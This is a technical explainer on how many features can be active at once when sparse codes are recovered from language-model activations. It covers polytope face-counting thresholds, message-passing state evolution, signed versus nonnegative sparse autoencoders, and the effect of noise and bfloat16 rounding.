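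In the three-direction example, P has corners at the origin, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} are sides of this quadrilateral, and {1, 2} is a diagonal. P has to include the origin because without it the three directions would form a triangle with {1, 2} as a side, even though recovery fails for that pair. Donoho and Tanner count the faces of the simplex without the zero code. Omitting the zero code makes no difference with more than 2d random directions, since the origin is then almost certainly inside their hull. The limiting thresholds are the same for smaller N too.

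### From face counts to two thresholds

There are C(N, k) supports of size k, each corresponding to one face of the simplex. The fraction of these faces that survive is therefore the fraction of supports that least-sum decoding recovers. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (Donoho and Tanner, 2009) states this as an exact identity for a fixed dictionary in general position.

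For random dictionaries, a formula of Affentranger and Schneider gives the expected number of lost faces. The formula is a sum over pairs of faces of the simplex, where one face contains the other and has too many dimensions to survive in d-dimensional space. Each pair contributes the product of two angles, one measuring how the smaller face sits inside the larger one and the other how the larger face sits in the simplex. The number of larger faces and both angles grow or shrink exponentially with N, so for large N the sign of the combined exponent determines whether the expected number of lost faces tends to zero or grows without limit.

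The fraction of faces that survive projection by a Gaussian dictionary tends to one below the typical threshold and to zero above it. Below the uniform threshold, the expected number of lost faces tends to zero, so every face almost certainly survives.

The uniform requirement is much stricter because there are so many supports. With 65,536 features, there are more than 10^620 supports of size 213. To be confident that none of them fails, the chance that any particular one fails must be smaller than 1 in 10^620.

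At δ = ½ (two features per dimension), the typical threshold is about 0.558 and the uniform threshold is about 0.134. With random directions of either sign, the typical threshold for only-solution uniqueness reaches zero at this same δ. Choosing the solution with the smallest total therefore raises the number of active features that can typically be recovered from almost none to more than half the number of dimensions.

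### A formula for the typical threshold

The exponents in the face-counting argument involve angles that are awkward to compute. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, found a much simpler expression by studying a fast iterative decoder. In the notation used here, it is

ρ = max over t ≥ 0 of [1 − (κ/δ)G(t)] / [1 + t² − κG(t)],

G(t) = (1 + t²)Φ(−t) − tφ(t),

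where φ is the standard normal density, Φ is its distribution function, and κ is 1 for nonnegative codes and 2 for signed ones.

The decoder starts with all strengths at zero. At each step it computes the residual, the part of the activation that the current strengths do not explain. It takes the inner product of the residual with each feature direction and adds the result to that feature's current strength. It then subtracts a threshold from every strength and sets negative results to zero. The first step alone is a one-step readout with a bias and a ReLU.

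Before thresholding, the value for each feature is its true strength plus interference from the errors in all the other strengths. Two independent random unit vectors have an inner product with mean zero and variance 1/d. If the average squared error per feature is e, the N errors produce interference with variance v = Ne/d = e/δ. The interference is a sum of many small terms, so we can treat it as normally distributed.

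Now set the threshold at t standard deviations of the interference, t√v, and work out the new error for each kind of feature.

An inactive feature has a true strength of zero, so it causes an error only when the interference exceeds the threshold, and the error equals the excess. The average squared error is vG(t), because G(t) is the average of (Z − t)² for a standard normal variable Z, counted as zero when Z is below t. For signed codes, the interference can cross a threshold on either side of zero, which doubles this term.

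An active feature whose strength is large compared with the interference stays above the threshold. Its new estimate equals the true strength plus the interference minus t√v. The interference adds v to the average squared error and the subtraction adds vt², for a total of v(1 + t²).

A fraction k/N = ρδ of the features is active, so the new average squared error is

v × [ρδ(1 + t²) + (1 − ρδ)G(t)].

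Since v = e/δ, the error shrinks when the expression in square brackets is less than δ. Solving this inequality for ρ gives the quotient in the formula with κ = 1, and choosing the best t gives the maximum.

Donoho and colleagues call this recursion state evolution. It does not require active features to be strong, because for a given noise level a feature's average squared error increases with its strength, approaching v(1 + t²) from below. The bracket is thus an upper limit on the growth of the error at every step, and it becomes exact as the error approaches zero. The threshold therefore depends on how many features are active and not on the distribution of their strengths, in agreement with the face argument.

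At δ = ½, the best t is about 0.506, so 1 + t² is 1.256 and G(t) is 0.207. The formula then gives ρ = 0.558, the same value as the face counts. At this threshold, 27.9% of all features are active. They contribute 0.35 to the bracket and the inactive features contribute 0.15, for the required total of ½.

The maximum has a simpler description. Setting the derivative of the quotient to zero gives the curve in terms of t:

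δ = φ(t) / [φ(t) + tΦ(t)]

ρ = 1 − tΦ(−t)/φ(t).

Each t gives one point on the curve. These equations also imply that Φ(−t) = (d − k)/(N − k), a relation that appears in different notation in Stojnic's paper. The left side is the fraction of inactive features that exceed the threshold by chance, so about d − k of them do. Together with the k active features, they make d nonzero strengths, one for each dimension.

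The derivation treats the interference as fresh normal noise at every step. This is false for the decoder described so far, because after the first step its errors depend on the same dictionary that produces the interference. Donoho and colleagues report that, as a result, ordinary iterative thresholding fails at significantly smaller ρ than linear programming, even with the best settings. Their decoder, approximate message passing, corrects for this dependence by adding a multiple of the previous residual to the new one. The multiplier is the number of nonzero strengths in the current estimate divided by d. In experiments with N = 1,000 and 50 random problems at each setting, the corrected decoder failed where the formula predicted.

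The agreement between the formula and the polytope thresholds was originally numerical. Stojnic later proved it for both nonnegative and signed codes. He took an expression for the typical threshold from a separate probabilistic analysis of least-sum decoding and showed that the face-counting exponents cancel exactly when it is substituted into them. Bayati and Montanari proved that state evolution correctly describes the message-passing decoder. The same typical threshold therefore follows from the geometry and from a direct analysis of the linear program, and the message-passing algorithm reaches it.

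Donoho and colleagues show that if the iterative decoder's thresholding step is replaced with any other function that acts on one feature at a time, the relative improvement predicted by state evolution vanishes as δ tends to zero. This result covers only one family of algorithms, and only decoders that have to work for any distribution of strengths. It does not rule out other efficient decoders that recover a number of active features between this limit and the d − 1 of the sparsest-code rule.

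Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari (2013), in *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, restate the condition in terms of removing noise. Suppose someone sees every entry of a nonnegative code directly, but with independent normal noise of variance one, and estimates each entry separately by subtracting a threshold and setting negative values to zero. With the best threshold and the least favourable feature strengths, the average squared error per entry is a number M that depends only on the fraction of active features. Recovery from an activation without noise succeeds when δ is greater than M, so M is also the number of dimensions needed per feature.

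### Active features in 4,096 dimensions

For N = 65,536 there are 16 features per dimension, so δ = 1/16. The best threshold is t ≈ 1.641, which gives ρ ≈ 0.203, or about 832 active features. For N = 1,048,576, δ = 1/256 and the best threshold is t ≈ 2.696, which gives ρ ≈ 0.102, or about 418 active features. Storing 16 times as many features roughly halves the number that can be active at once.

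Below the threshold, the message-passing decoder converges quickly. With 65,536 features, 416 of them active (half the limit), and the same value of t, the predicted squared error falls by at least 37% at each step.

The uniform threshold has no comparably simple formula, but we can find it numerically as the point where the exponent for the expected number of lost faces reaches zero. The table gives both limits for d = 4,096, along with values from two approximations for small δ.

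| Features N | δ | Typical limit on k | Typical, small-δ approximation | Uniform limit on k | Uniform, small-δ approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1/2 | 2,286 | 2,955 | 547 | not defined |
| 65,536 | 1/16 | 832 | 739 | 213 | 500 |
| 1,048,576 | 1/256 | 418 | 369 | 118 | 176 |

*Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* proves the approximations as limits for δ tending to zero. For the typical threshold the limit is

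ρ ≈ 1 / (2 ln(1/δ)),

and for the uniform threshold it is

ρ ≈ 1 / (2e ln(1/(2√π δ))).

The first follows from state evolution. The threshold has to be high enough to suppress a very large number of inactive features. At t = √(2 ln(1/δ)), their contribution becomes negligible compared with δ, but each active feature adds an error of t². The active features together contribute about ρδt², which must be less than δ, so ρ can be at most about 1/t².

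The typical approximation is about 11% too low at δ = 1/16 and 12% too low at δ = 1/256. The uniform approximation is much worse. It approaches the true curve slowly from above, and it overstates what the dictionary can guarantee by a factor of about 2.3 for 65,536 features and 1.5 for a million. At δ = ½ its logarithm is negative. The ratio of the typical threshold to the uniform one is between 3.5 and 4.2 in the table, higher than the e ≈ 2.7 suggested by the two limits.

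These values give the missing constant C in the bound d ≥ Ck ln(N/k). At the typical threshold, C is about 1.13 for 65,536 features and 1.25 for 1,048,576, and it rises towards 2 as δ tends to zero. At the uniform threshold, C is about 3.4 and 3.8 for the same feature counts, and it rises towards 2e ≈ 5.4. In the earlier illustration of a million features with 100 active, the exact typical threshold gives about 1,200 dimensions, compared with about 920 when C is one.

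Even the uniform limit implies a geometry very different from that of two or three dimensions. If we scatter many random points in a plane, most of them lie inside the convex hull, and a segment between two of its corners usually crosses the interior. With 65,536 random points in 4,096 dimensions, almost certainly every point is a corner, every segment between two points is an edge, and every larger group of up to about 213 points spans a face. For group sizes between 213 and 832, some groups don't span a face, but they are a vanishing fraction of the total.

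The thresholds are limits for large dimensions. Donoho and Tanner tested them at finite size in one experiment in *Counting faces*, using N = 10,000 and between 10 and 100 dimensions (δ from 0.001 to 0.01). They ran 44,000 random trials with k near the predicted limit. The change from success to failure was relatively abrupt, though not a true jump, and followed the theoretical curve closely. They also proved that the thresholds remain valid when N grows faster than d, provided ln N is small compared with d. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, ln N is about 14.

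### Dictionaries that are not Gaussian

A trained network's feature directions are unlikely to be independent normal draws. The face-counting proofs assume such draws because they use the fact that a Gaussian projection favours no orientation. Donoho and Tanner therefore tested other dictionaries in an experiment that took 6.8 years of processor time.

They solved 2,948,000 optimisation problems with eight kinds of non-Gaussian random matrix, including matrices of zeros and ones, matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 in various proportions, random rows of a discrete cosine transform or a Hadamard matrix, and sparse binary matrices related to expander graphs. For each kind they tested nonnegative and signed codes with random supports. The nonnegative strengths were uniform between 0 and 1. Most tests used N = 200, 400 and 1,600, and at the largest size δ ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. At each combination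 of N, d and k they ran 200 problems per kind of matrix, and 1,000 for the Gaussian baseline. A trial succeeded if the decoder's answer matched the true code to six digits.

On a plot, the values of ρ at which half the trials succeeded were nearly indistinguishable from the Gaussian curves. Statistical tests nevertheless rejected the hypothesis that success rates at a given finite size exactly match those for Gaussian matrices. The differences shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, and the data were consistent with the same threshold in the limit. The band in which success turns to failure narrowed at the same rate.

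The largest discrepancies came from very sparse matrices with few rows. If 90% of the entries are zero and d is small, some columns are linearly dependent by chance, and each dependency can destroy faces. For most sparse matrices the discrepancy had disappeared by N = 1,600, but matrices with entries of −1, 0 and 1, 90% of them zero, still deviated somewhat.

Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari (2015), in *Universality in Polytope Phase Transitions and Message Passing Algorithms*, prove that the typical threshold for signed codes is the same for all matrices with independent entries that have mean zero, equal variance and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, even if the entries have different distributions. The theorem also requires each entry to include an independent normal component, which may be arbitrarily small. They regard this requirement as an artefact of the proof. They analyse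 the message-passing decoder and show that its behaviour in high dimensions depends only on the means and variances of the entries. Their threshold theorem does not cover nonnegative codes, so the evidence that the threshold is universal for these codes comes mainly from the experiment.

Several properties of a real dictionary fall outside both results. The smallest δ in the non-Gaussian tests at N = 1,600 was 0.1, whereas a million features in 4,096 dimensions give δ ≈ 0.004. The trials in *Counting faces* reached that range, but only with Gaussian matrices. Experiments of this kind also cannot test the uniform threshold, because a few hundred random supports will not reveal a failure that affects one support in 10^620. The supports were also drawn uniformly, whereas features in text are active in recurring combinations.

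The most serious gap concerns how the directions are arranged. Donoho and Tanner acknowledge that all their matrices have a certain air of "orthogonality" or "weak independence". A matrix whose entries are all equal is a trivial counterexample to universality, and the cyclic polytopes described earlier do much better than random matrices. Learned features could be easier or harder to recover than features with random directions.

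Dictionaries with related features could do worse than random ones. Suppose a dictionary has one direction for French text, one for legal text and a third for French legal text that is exactly the average of the other two. One unit of the third feature then produces the same activation as half a unit of each of the others, and both codes have a total strength of 1. Least-sum decoding therefore cannot distinguish the two codes, even when the third feature is the only one active. If the third direction were slightly shorter than this average, the decoder would always choose the wrong code. Adding dimensions would not help as long as the three directions kept this relationship. Such arrangements practically never occur in a random dictionary, so the limits of 832 and 418 do not account for them.

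## How much capacity does knowing the signs add?

The limits for nonnegative codes rely on knowing each feature's sign in advance. The sign doesn't have to be positive, because a feature that is always negative can be made positive by reversing its direction. With signed codes, an active feature can push the activation either way along its direction, so decoding has to determine which features are active and the sign of each.

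Knowing the signs adds a lot of capacity when directions are random and there are two features per dimension (δ = ½). *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* gives typical thresholds of 0.558 for nonnegative codes and 0.385 for signed ones, and uniform thresholds of 0.134 and 0.089, respectively. The difference is much smaller when a dictionary has hundreds of features per dimension.

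### Signed codes as nonnegative codes over 2N directions

We can turn any signed code into a nonnegative one by giving each feature two entries, one for positive strength and one for negative strength. Write z = u − v, where u and v are both nonnegative. Then

x = Az = Au + (−A)v,

so (u, v) is a nonnegative code for the same activation in a dictionary of 2N directions, made up of the columns of A and their opposites.

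Least-sum decoding gives the same answer in both forms. If some feature had positive entries in both u and v, we could subtract the smaller entry from both, which would lower the total without changing the activation. The least-sum code therefore never uses a direction and its opposite together. The total of u and v is then the sum of the absolute values in z, which is what signed decoding minimises.

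In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, least-sum decoding recovers every nonnegative pair. Adding the opposite of each direction gives six directions at 60-degree intervals, which form a hexagon. There are 12 ways to choose two different features and a sign for each, but the hexagon has only six sides, each joining one of the original directions to the opposite of another. Least-sum decoding therefore recovers two active features when their signs differ, but fails when their signs agree, because the third feature's direction with the opposite sign lies between theirs.

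Success with signed codes depends on the signs as well as the support, so the typical threshold refers to almost all combinations of supports and signs, and the uniform threshold refers to every combination. The cross-polytope replaces the simplex. It is a higher-dimensional octahedron whose 2N corners are the codes with a single active feature, at strength 1 or −1.

The test now requires a vector h whose inner product with each active direction equals that feature's sign, and whose inner product with each inactive direction lies strictly between −1 and 1. Each inactive feature imposes two conditions instead of one. The opposites of the active directions impose no extra conditions, because if a direction's inner product with h is 1, its opposite's is −1.

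This leaves 2(N − k) inactive directions to rule out, as many as in a nonnegative problem with 2N − k features. The formula for the typical threshold gives exactly this correspondence. Setting κ = 2 and maximising over t gives

δ = 2φ(t) / [2φ(t) + t(2Φ(t) − 1)]

ρ = 1 − tΦ(−t)/φ(t).

The expression for ρ is the same as for nonnegative codes. Comparing the two curves at equal t shows that N signed features have the same typical limit on k as 2N − k nonnegative features with independent random directions. When k is small compared with N, the signed threshold at δ therefore nearly equals the nonnegative threshold at δ/2.

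A dictionary of opposite pairs behaves like one with independent directions because the threshold depends on the average squared error that interference causes in the inactive features. Positive and negative interference contribute equally to this average, so it doubles whether or not the two events are independent.

### The advantage at different dictionary sizes

The table compares the limits on k for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. We use the formula for the typical limits on signed codes. It gives 0.386 at δ = ½, slightly more than the published 0.3848. The uniform limits on signed codes come from the same exponent calculation as before, with the face counts and angles of the cross-polytope.

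| Features N | N/d | Typical, nonnegative | Typical, signed | Uniform, nonnegative | Uniform, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 2 | 2,286 | 1,580 | 547 | 366 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 832 | 673 | 213 | 177 |
| 1,048,576 | 256 | 418 | 370 | 118 | 106 |

Knowing the signs raises the typical limit by 45% at two features per dimension, 24% at 16 and 13% at 256. At 4,096 features per dimension, or about 17 million in total, it raises the limit by 9%, from about 252 to about 274.

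The advantage shrinks because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of features. For large N/d, the typical limit is roughly d / (2 ln(N/d)). Allowing both signs doubles the number of directions, which adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the logarithm however large the dictionary already is. The relative advantage of nonnegative codes is then about

ln 2 / ln(N/d) = 1 / log₂(N/d).

This predicts 25%, 12.5% and 8.3% for the three larger dictionaries, close to the values above. The advantage halves when we square the number of features per dimension.

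In the limit of small δ, the advantage vanishes to leading order. *Counting faces* proves that both typical thresholds have the same limiting formula. For the uniform threshold of signed codes, the limiting formula is

ρ ≈ 1 / (2e ln(1/(√π δ))).

Putting δ/2 in place of δ in the nonnegative formula gives the same expression, as the doubled dictionary suggests.

Counting bits gives a rough intuition for the same trend, because the signs make up a smaller share of the information as the dictionary grows. A list of k active features out of N takes about k log₂(eN/k) bits when k is much smaller than N, and the signs take another k bits. At the signed limits in the table, identifying an active feature takes about 8 bits with 65,536 features and about 13 bits with 1,048,576, while its sign always takes one.

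The bit count correctly implies that knowing the signs adds capacity, but it underestimates the gain. It implies advantages of about 12% and 8% for these two dictionaries, while the actual advantages are 24% and 13%. It also isn't a proper bound, because the activation consists of real numbers, and without noise a real number can carry any amount of information.

### The best arrangements for signed codes

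Knowing the signs adds far more capacity when the directions are carefully arranged. Least-sum decoding can then recover every nonnegative code with up to d/2 active features, no matter how many features the dictionary contains. One such arrangement shifts a cyclic polytope so that one corner lies at the origin and uses the other corners as the directions.

Signed codes cannot match this. Recovering every code with k active features, whatever their signs, requires the convex hull of the N directions and their opposites to be a k-neighborly centrally symmetric polytope. This means that any k of its corners form a face as long as no two of them are opposites. Linial and Novik prove that the largest possible k is of order

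d / (1 + log(N/d)),

up to constant factors.

For signed codes, even a few more features than dimensions can lower the limit. Linial and Novik cite an older result of McMullen and Shephard that with at least d + 2 features, k can be at most (d + 1)/3, rounded down. In 4,096 dimensions, this is 1,365, compared with 2,048 for nonnegative codes. In four dimensions, a nonnegative dictionary of any size can make every pair of active features recoverable, but a signed dictionary can do so only if it has fewer than six features.

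A packing argument proves the general limit. Let P be the convex hull of the directions and their opposites, and suppose least-sum decoding recovers every signed code with up to 2s active features. Choose many groups of s features so that any two groups share at most s/2 features. For each group, shift a copy of P by twice the average of the group's directions. Every shifted copy fits inside P scaled by a factor of 3, which has 3^d times the volume of P.

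The copies cannot overlap. If two did, the difference between their groups' average directions would lie in the interior of P, so some code with a total below 1 would produce it. But we can write this difference as a signed code, with strength 1/s for each feature that appears only in the first group and −1/s for each feature that appears only in the second. This code has between s and 2s active features, so its total is at least 1. By assumption, no other code for the same activation has a smaller total, which contradicts the existence of a code with a total below 1.

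There can therefore be at most 3^d groups. Since at least (CN/s)^(s/2) groups are available for some constant C, s is at most of order d/log(N/d).

The argument depends on allowing negative strengths. Subtracting one nonnegative code from another usually gives a code with both signs, and a guarantee for nonnegative codes doesn't apply to that difference.

The cyclic arrangement fails for signed codes because its directions get closer together as N grows. Suppose two nearly identical directions are active with strengths 1 and −1. They almost cancel, so the activation is very short, even though the true code has a total absolute strength of 2. If P contains a ball of radius r around the origin, any activation of length L has a signed code with a total of at most L/r. So when two directions are less than 2r apart, another code has a total below 2, and least-sum decoding returns the wrong code.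 This cancellation can't happen with nonnegative codes, so the directions can be as close together as we like, at least without noise.

Random dictionaries make no use of this freedom. Among 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions there are about two billion pairs, and even the closest pair is about 84 degrees apart. The large gap between the best arrangements therefore doesn't carry over to random directions, where allowing both signs only doubles the number of directions to rule out.

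For signed codes, random directions are also the best possible up to a constant factor. Linial and Novik use a probabilistic argument to prove that such polytopes exist, and they leave open how to construct them explicitly. At two features per dimension, their proof guarantees at least d/400, or about 10 active features in 4,096 dimensions, while the exact threshold for random directions is 366. For nonnegative codes, random directions fall short of the best arrangement by a factor that keeps growing with N/d.

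### Do trained models use both signs?

The limits that apply to a residual stream depend on whether the model uses both ends of a direction. The usual SAE encoders assume that it does not. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that this assumption splits concepts such as male and female, or positive and negative sentiment, into separate features. Their alternative keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. In one example, a single feature has positive strength on "man" and negative strength on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

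On activations from GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK SAEs had lower reconstruction error relative to activation size than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at most sparsity levels. The language models also predicted text best when AbsTopK reconstructions replaced the original activations.

Zhu and colleagues also used individual features to steer the models towards refusing harmful requests. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, the score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, rose from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK and to 78.2 with TopK. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with TopK. At layer 12 of Gemma2-2B, the HarmBench scores were nearly equal, at 70.2 with AbsTopK and 69.8 with TopK, but MMLU accuracy was 51.3 with AbsTopK and 49.1 with TopK.

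In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) found the opposite for reconstruction. They compared TopK and AbsTopK on layer 12 of the language model Pythia-160M and on the vision model DINOv2-Base. Both models have 768 dimensions, and every SAE had 4,096 features with 40 active at a time. They trained both kinds of SAE with the same procedure and also ran tests on synthetic data.

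| Data | Squared error, TopK | Squared error, AbsTopK | Dictionary similarity, TopK | Dictionary similarity, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, independent directions | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.606 | 0.935 |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.633 | 0.804 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.836 | 0.862 |

Dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched directions from two training runs. It was higher for AbsTopK than for TopK on all four datasets. On Pythia-160M, AbsTopK's supports were also more consistent, with an overlap between runs of 0.631 compared with 0.398 for TopK. But AbsTopK's reconstruction error was about 7% higher on Pythia-160M and 8% higher on DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain why this disagrees with the earlier result.

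The synthetic results are what we would expect from the doubled dictionary. Feature strengths were equally likely to be positive or negative, so a nonnegative SAE would have needed 8,192 directions to represent the 4,096 features, but it had only 4,096. The geometry did not rule out recovery, because the typical limit for signed codes with independent random directions of this size is about 182 active features, and the test used 40. A signed SAE with a five-step encoder and a penalty on overlap between directions reduced the error on this dataset to 0.001.

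Neither result on real activations shows whether the model's features are signed. Every k-sparse nonnegative code is also a valid signed code, so for a given dictionary the best signed reconstruction is at least as good as the best nonnegative one. AbsTopK could therefore have lower error just because it has more codes to choose from. If its error is higher, the cause must be the encoder or training, because an ideal signed SAE could have reproduced the nonnegative solution.

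The results for the five-step encoder support this explanation. On Pythia-160M, the signed SAE with this encoder had an error of 0.148, lower than that of either one-step design. However, Nelson and colleagues did not test a nonnegative SAE with several encoding steps, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the signs.

### Half as many features

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether an SAE needs fewer features if they can be negative as well as positive. If a fraction p of N features come in exactly opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs only N(1 − p/2) directions. One part of the proposed SAE's encoder determines whether a feature is positive, negative or inactive, and another sets its strength.

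On synthetic data with 128 signed features in 512 dimensions, a sign-aware SAE with 128 directions had a squared error of 0.009963. A nonnegative gated SAE had almost the same error with 256 directions, 0.009956, but a higher error with 128 directions, 0.012981. When the features are signed, one signed direction can therefore replace two nonnegative ones.

The researchers tested real activations from the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, both with 2,048 dimensions. They compared a sign-aware SAE with 16,384 features to nonnegative gated SAEs with 32,768 and 16,384 features, each with about 64 active. The table gives the difference in R², the share of variance that the reconstruction explains. A positive number favours the sign-aware SAE.

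| Activations | Against 32,768 nonnegative features | Against 16,384 nonnegative features |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | +0.0001 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | +0.016 | +0.017 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | +0.022 | +0.013 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.007 | −0.006 |

The MLP and attention outputs are the vectors that the two parts of a layer add to the residual stream. The benefit of signs is clear only for the MLP outputs. For the residual stream itself, the signed and nonnegative half-width dictionaries both match the full-width nonnegative one almost exactly, so this result is no evidence that signs reduce the number of features needed there.

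The full-width comparison has another weakness, because many features in the nonnegative SAEs never activated. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, about 74% of the 32,768 features were dead, leaving about 8,600 in use.

The choice of signed SAE also mattered. On the same MLP output, with 32,768 features each, the sign-aware SAE reached an R² of 0.741, the nonnegative gated SAE reached 0.711, and AbsTopK, which is also signed, reached 0.666. The encoders differed in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signs.

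The researchers also counted how many features in the trained SAEs were active on at least 32 tokens with each sign, with enough variation to estimate both strengths. In the residual stream of Pythia-1B, 44% to 48% of the sign-aware SAE's features qualified, depending on its width. For SmolLM3-3B, 4% to 8% did. With AbsTopK, essentially 100% qualified for both models. Both types of SAE used the same activations from each model, so the percentages depend at least as much on the SAE as on the model.

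### Opposite directions without opposite meanings

Two unrelated features can share a line, with opposite signs, if they are rarely active together, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. A feature that is active with both signs therefore need not represent a concept and its opposite. If two features are equally common and never active together, and the cosine between their directions is c ≤ 0, projecting them onto the best single line loses an average of (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. The loss is zero for exactly opposite directions and half for perpendicular ones.

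*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* tests what the two signs of a feature mean. Two language models classified how the two sides of each feature were related, using examples of text that activated each side, without being told which kind of SAE the feature came from. Of the 135 sign-aware features with a consensus classification, two (1.5%) had coherent opposites. About 64% had unrelated sides, almost the same as the 65% for randomly paired features. The share for AbsTopK features was similar, at 59%.

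The judges' agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable for only 36% of the features. The test therefore doesn't rule out opposites that are hard to name. One clear case did turn up in the residual stream of Pythia-1B, a feature that contrasted concrete, countable nouns with abstract plurals.

Ordinary nonnegative dictionaries also contain opposite pairs. Nelson and colleagues credit Zhu and colleagues with finding that trained SAEs often contain a direction and its approximate opposite. In the blind test, the two directions were unrelated in meaning in 63% of the near-opposite pairs from nonnegative gated SAEs.

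An intervention experiment suggests that these pairs don't act as two ends of one scale. The researchers pushed activations both ways along a feature's direction and compared the changes in the model's next-token predictions. A score of 1 means the two pushes had exactly opposite effects. Signed features averaged 0.96 in Pythia-1B's residual stream and 0.80 in SmolLM3-3B's. Near-opposite pairs of nonnegative features scored between −0.38 and −0.71, so activating either member tended to change the predictions in similar ways. Random directions also scored below zero, because pushing either way mostly degraded the predictions.

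### What happens when a signed feature becomes two nonnegative ones

A nonnegative SAE can represent signed features by storing each direction and its opposite separately. This increases N but not k, because a feature has only one sign at a time. If all 65,536 features are signed, the nonnegative dictionary has 131,072 entries, and the limit is about 673 active features under either the signed or the nonnegative description. Using the nonnegative limit for 65,536 entries would incorrectly give 832.

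If only a fraction q of the features are signed, an inactive feature can cause an error in 1 + q ways on average. When signed and one-sided features are equally likely to be active, we can use κ = 1 + q in the typical-threshold formula. With half of 65,536 features signed, the limit is about 732. With 1,048,576 features, the limit is between 370 and 418 for any mixture, so uncertainty about signs matters relatively little for least-sum decoding with random directions.

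Only-solution uniqueness is much more sensitive to signed features, because splitting even one into two opposite directions violates the half-space condition. A row of ones cannot fix this, because if a direction has first coordinate 1, its opposite has −1.

Approximate opposites don't necessarily make the half-space condition fail. Suppose a dictionary in d = 4,096 dimensions contains 4,096 perpendicular directions and a near-opposite partner for each. The condition can still hold if every partner is tilted by more than about 1/√d radians, or 0.9 degrees, towards the same suitably chosen vector h. Tilts in unrelated directions may not help, even if they are much larger. A list of near-opposite pairs therefore isn't enough to determine whether the condition fails.

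## How do noise and limited precision lower the limit?

The thresholds so far assume that x equals Az exactly. A real activation may also contain small contributions that the dictionary doesn't describe, and computers round its coordinates. The model then becomes

x = Az + w

where w is an unknown error. A decoder can now only return a code close to the true one, and it can identify the active features only if they are strong enough. Suppose the feature directions have length 1 and w can have any length up to e. Turning off a feature of strength s moves the activation by a distance s. If s is at most 2e, the point halfway between the two activations is within e of both, so no decoder can tell from that point whether the feature is active.

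### How far the code can move

Write ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v. A dictionary satisfies the lower restricted isometry condition with constant γ > 0 if

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. Peng and colleagues build this condition into their definition of a dictionary. It strengthens the earlier requirement that A map no nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero.

Suppose the true code z is k-sparse and a decoder finds some k-sparse code z′ with Az′ within e of x. At least one such code exists, because z itself qualifies. Both Az and Az′ are within e of x, so they are at most 2e apart. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, and the condition gives

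‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2e/γ.

So no single strength can be wrong by more than 2e/γ. If exactly k features are active and each is stronger than 2e/γ, then z′ must include all of them. Since z′ can include at most k features, it includes no others, and the decoder finds the correct support.

For k = 1, the earlier dictionary with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) has γ = 0.447. The last two columns set this value because they are the closest pair, with a cosine of 0.8. An activation error of 0.01 can move the code by at most 0.045. The bound is tight, since an error of 0.316 can put the activation halfway between feature 2 and feature 3, each at strength 1.

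Random directions do well on this measure when few features are active. For 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions and k = 10, a standard inequality for Gaussian matrices shows that γ is almost certainly at least 0.6. The code then moves by at most about 3.3 times the activation error. This bound holds for every support and every error, but finding z′ may require an exhaustive search.

### The best arrangement under noise

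With the cyclic arrangement, every nonnegative code with up to (d − 1)/2 active features is unique, but the directions get closer together as N grows, which makes γ very small.

With d = 3 and k = 1, the directions correspond to the corners of a regular polygon. After we scale them to length 1, γ is sin(180°/N). The table shows the smallest error that can confuse two neighbouring features of strength 1.

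| Features N | γ | Smallest error that can confuse neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.0031 | 0.0022 |

More active features make the problem much worse. With N = 65,520 evenly spaced features in 4,095 dimensions, or 16 per dimension, four neighbouring features could have strengths (1, 0, 3, 0) or (0, 3, 0, 1). Both codes are nonnegative, and each has two active features, with none in common. Their difference, (1, −3, 3, −1), almost cancels any smoothly varying sequence, and the rows of this dictionary are smooth waves. The two activations are each about 4 units long but only 0.0029 apart, so γ is below 0.0007.

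For three active features, the codes (1, 0, 10, 0, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 10, 0, 1) produce activations about 16 units long and 0.00009 apart, and γ is below 0.000006. An unfavourable error in the activation could be magnified more than 300,000 times in the code.

Rounding alone can cause errors of this size. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many language models use, keeps about eight significant binary digits, and rounding to it typically adds an error of about 0.15% of the activation's length. In the example with three active features, this error is about 0.024. If it points in a random direction, about 1/64 of its length, or 0.0004, lies along the line between the two activations. That is four times the distance between them, so a decoder would do little better than chance at choosing between the codes. With two active features, the corresponding part of the error is about 0.0001, and a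 decoder could still tell the codes apart.

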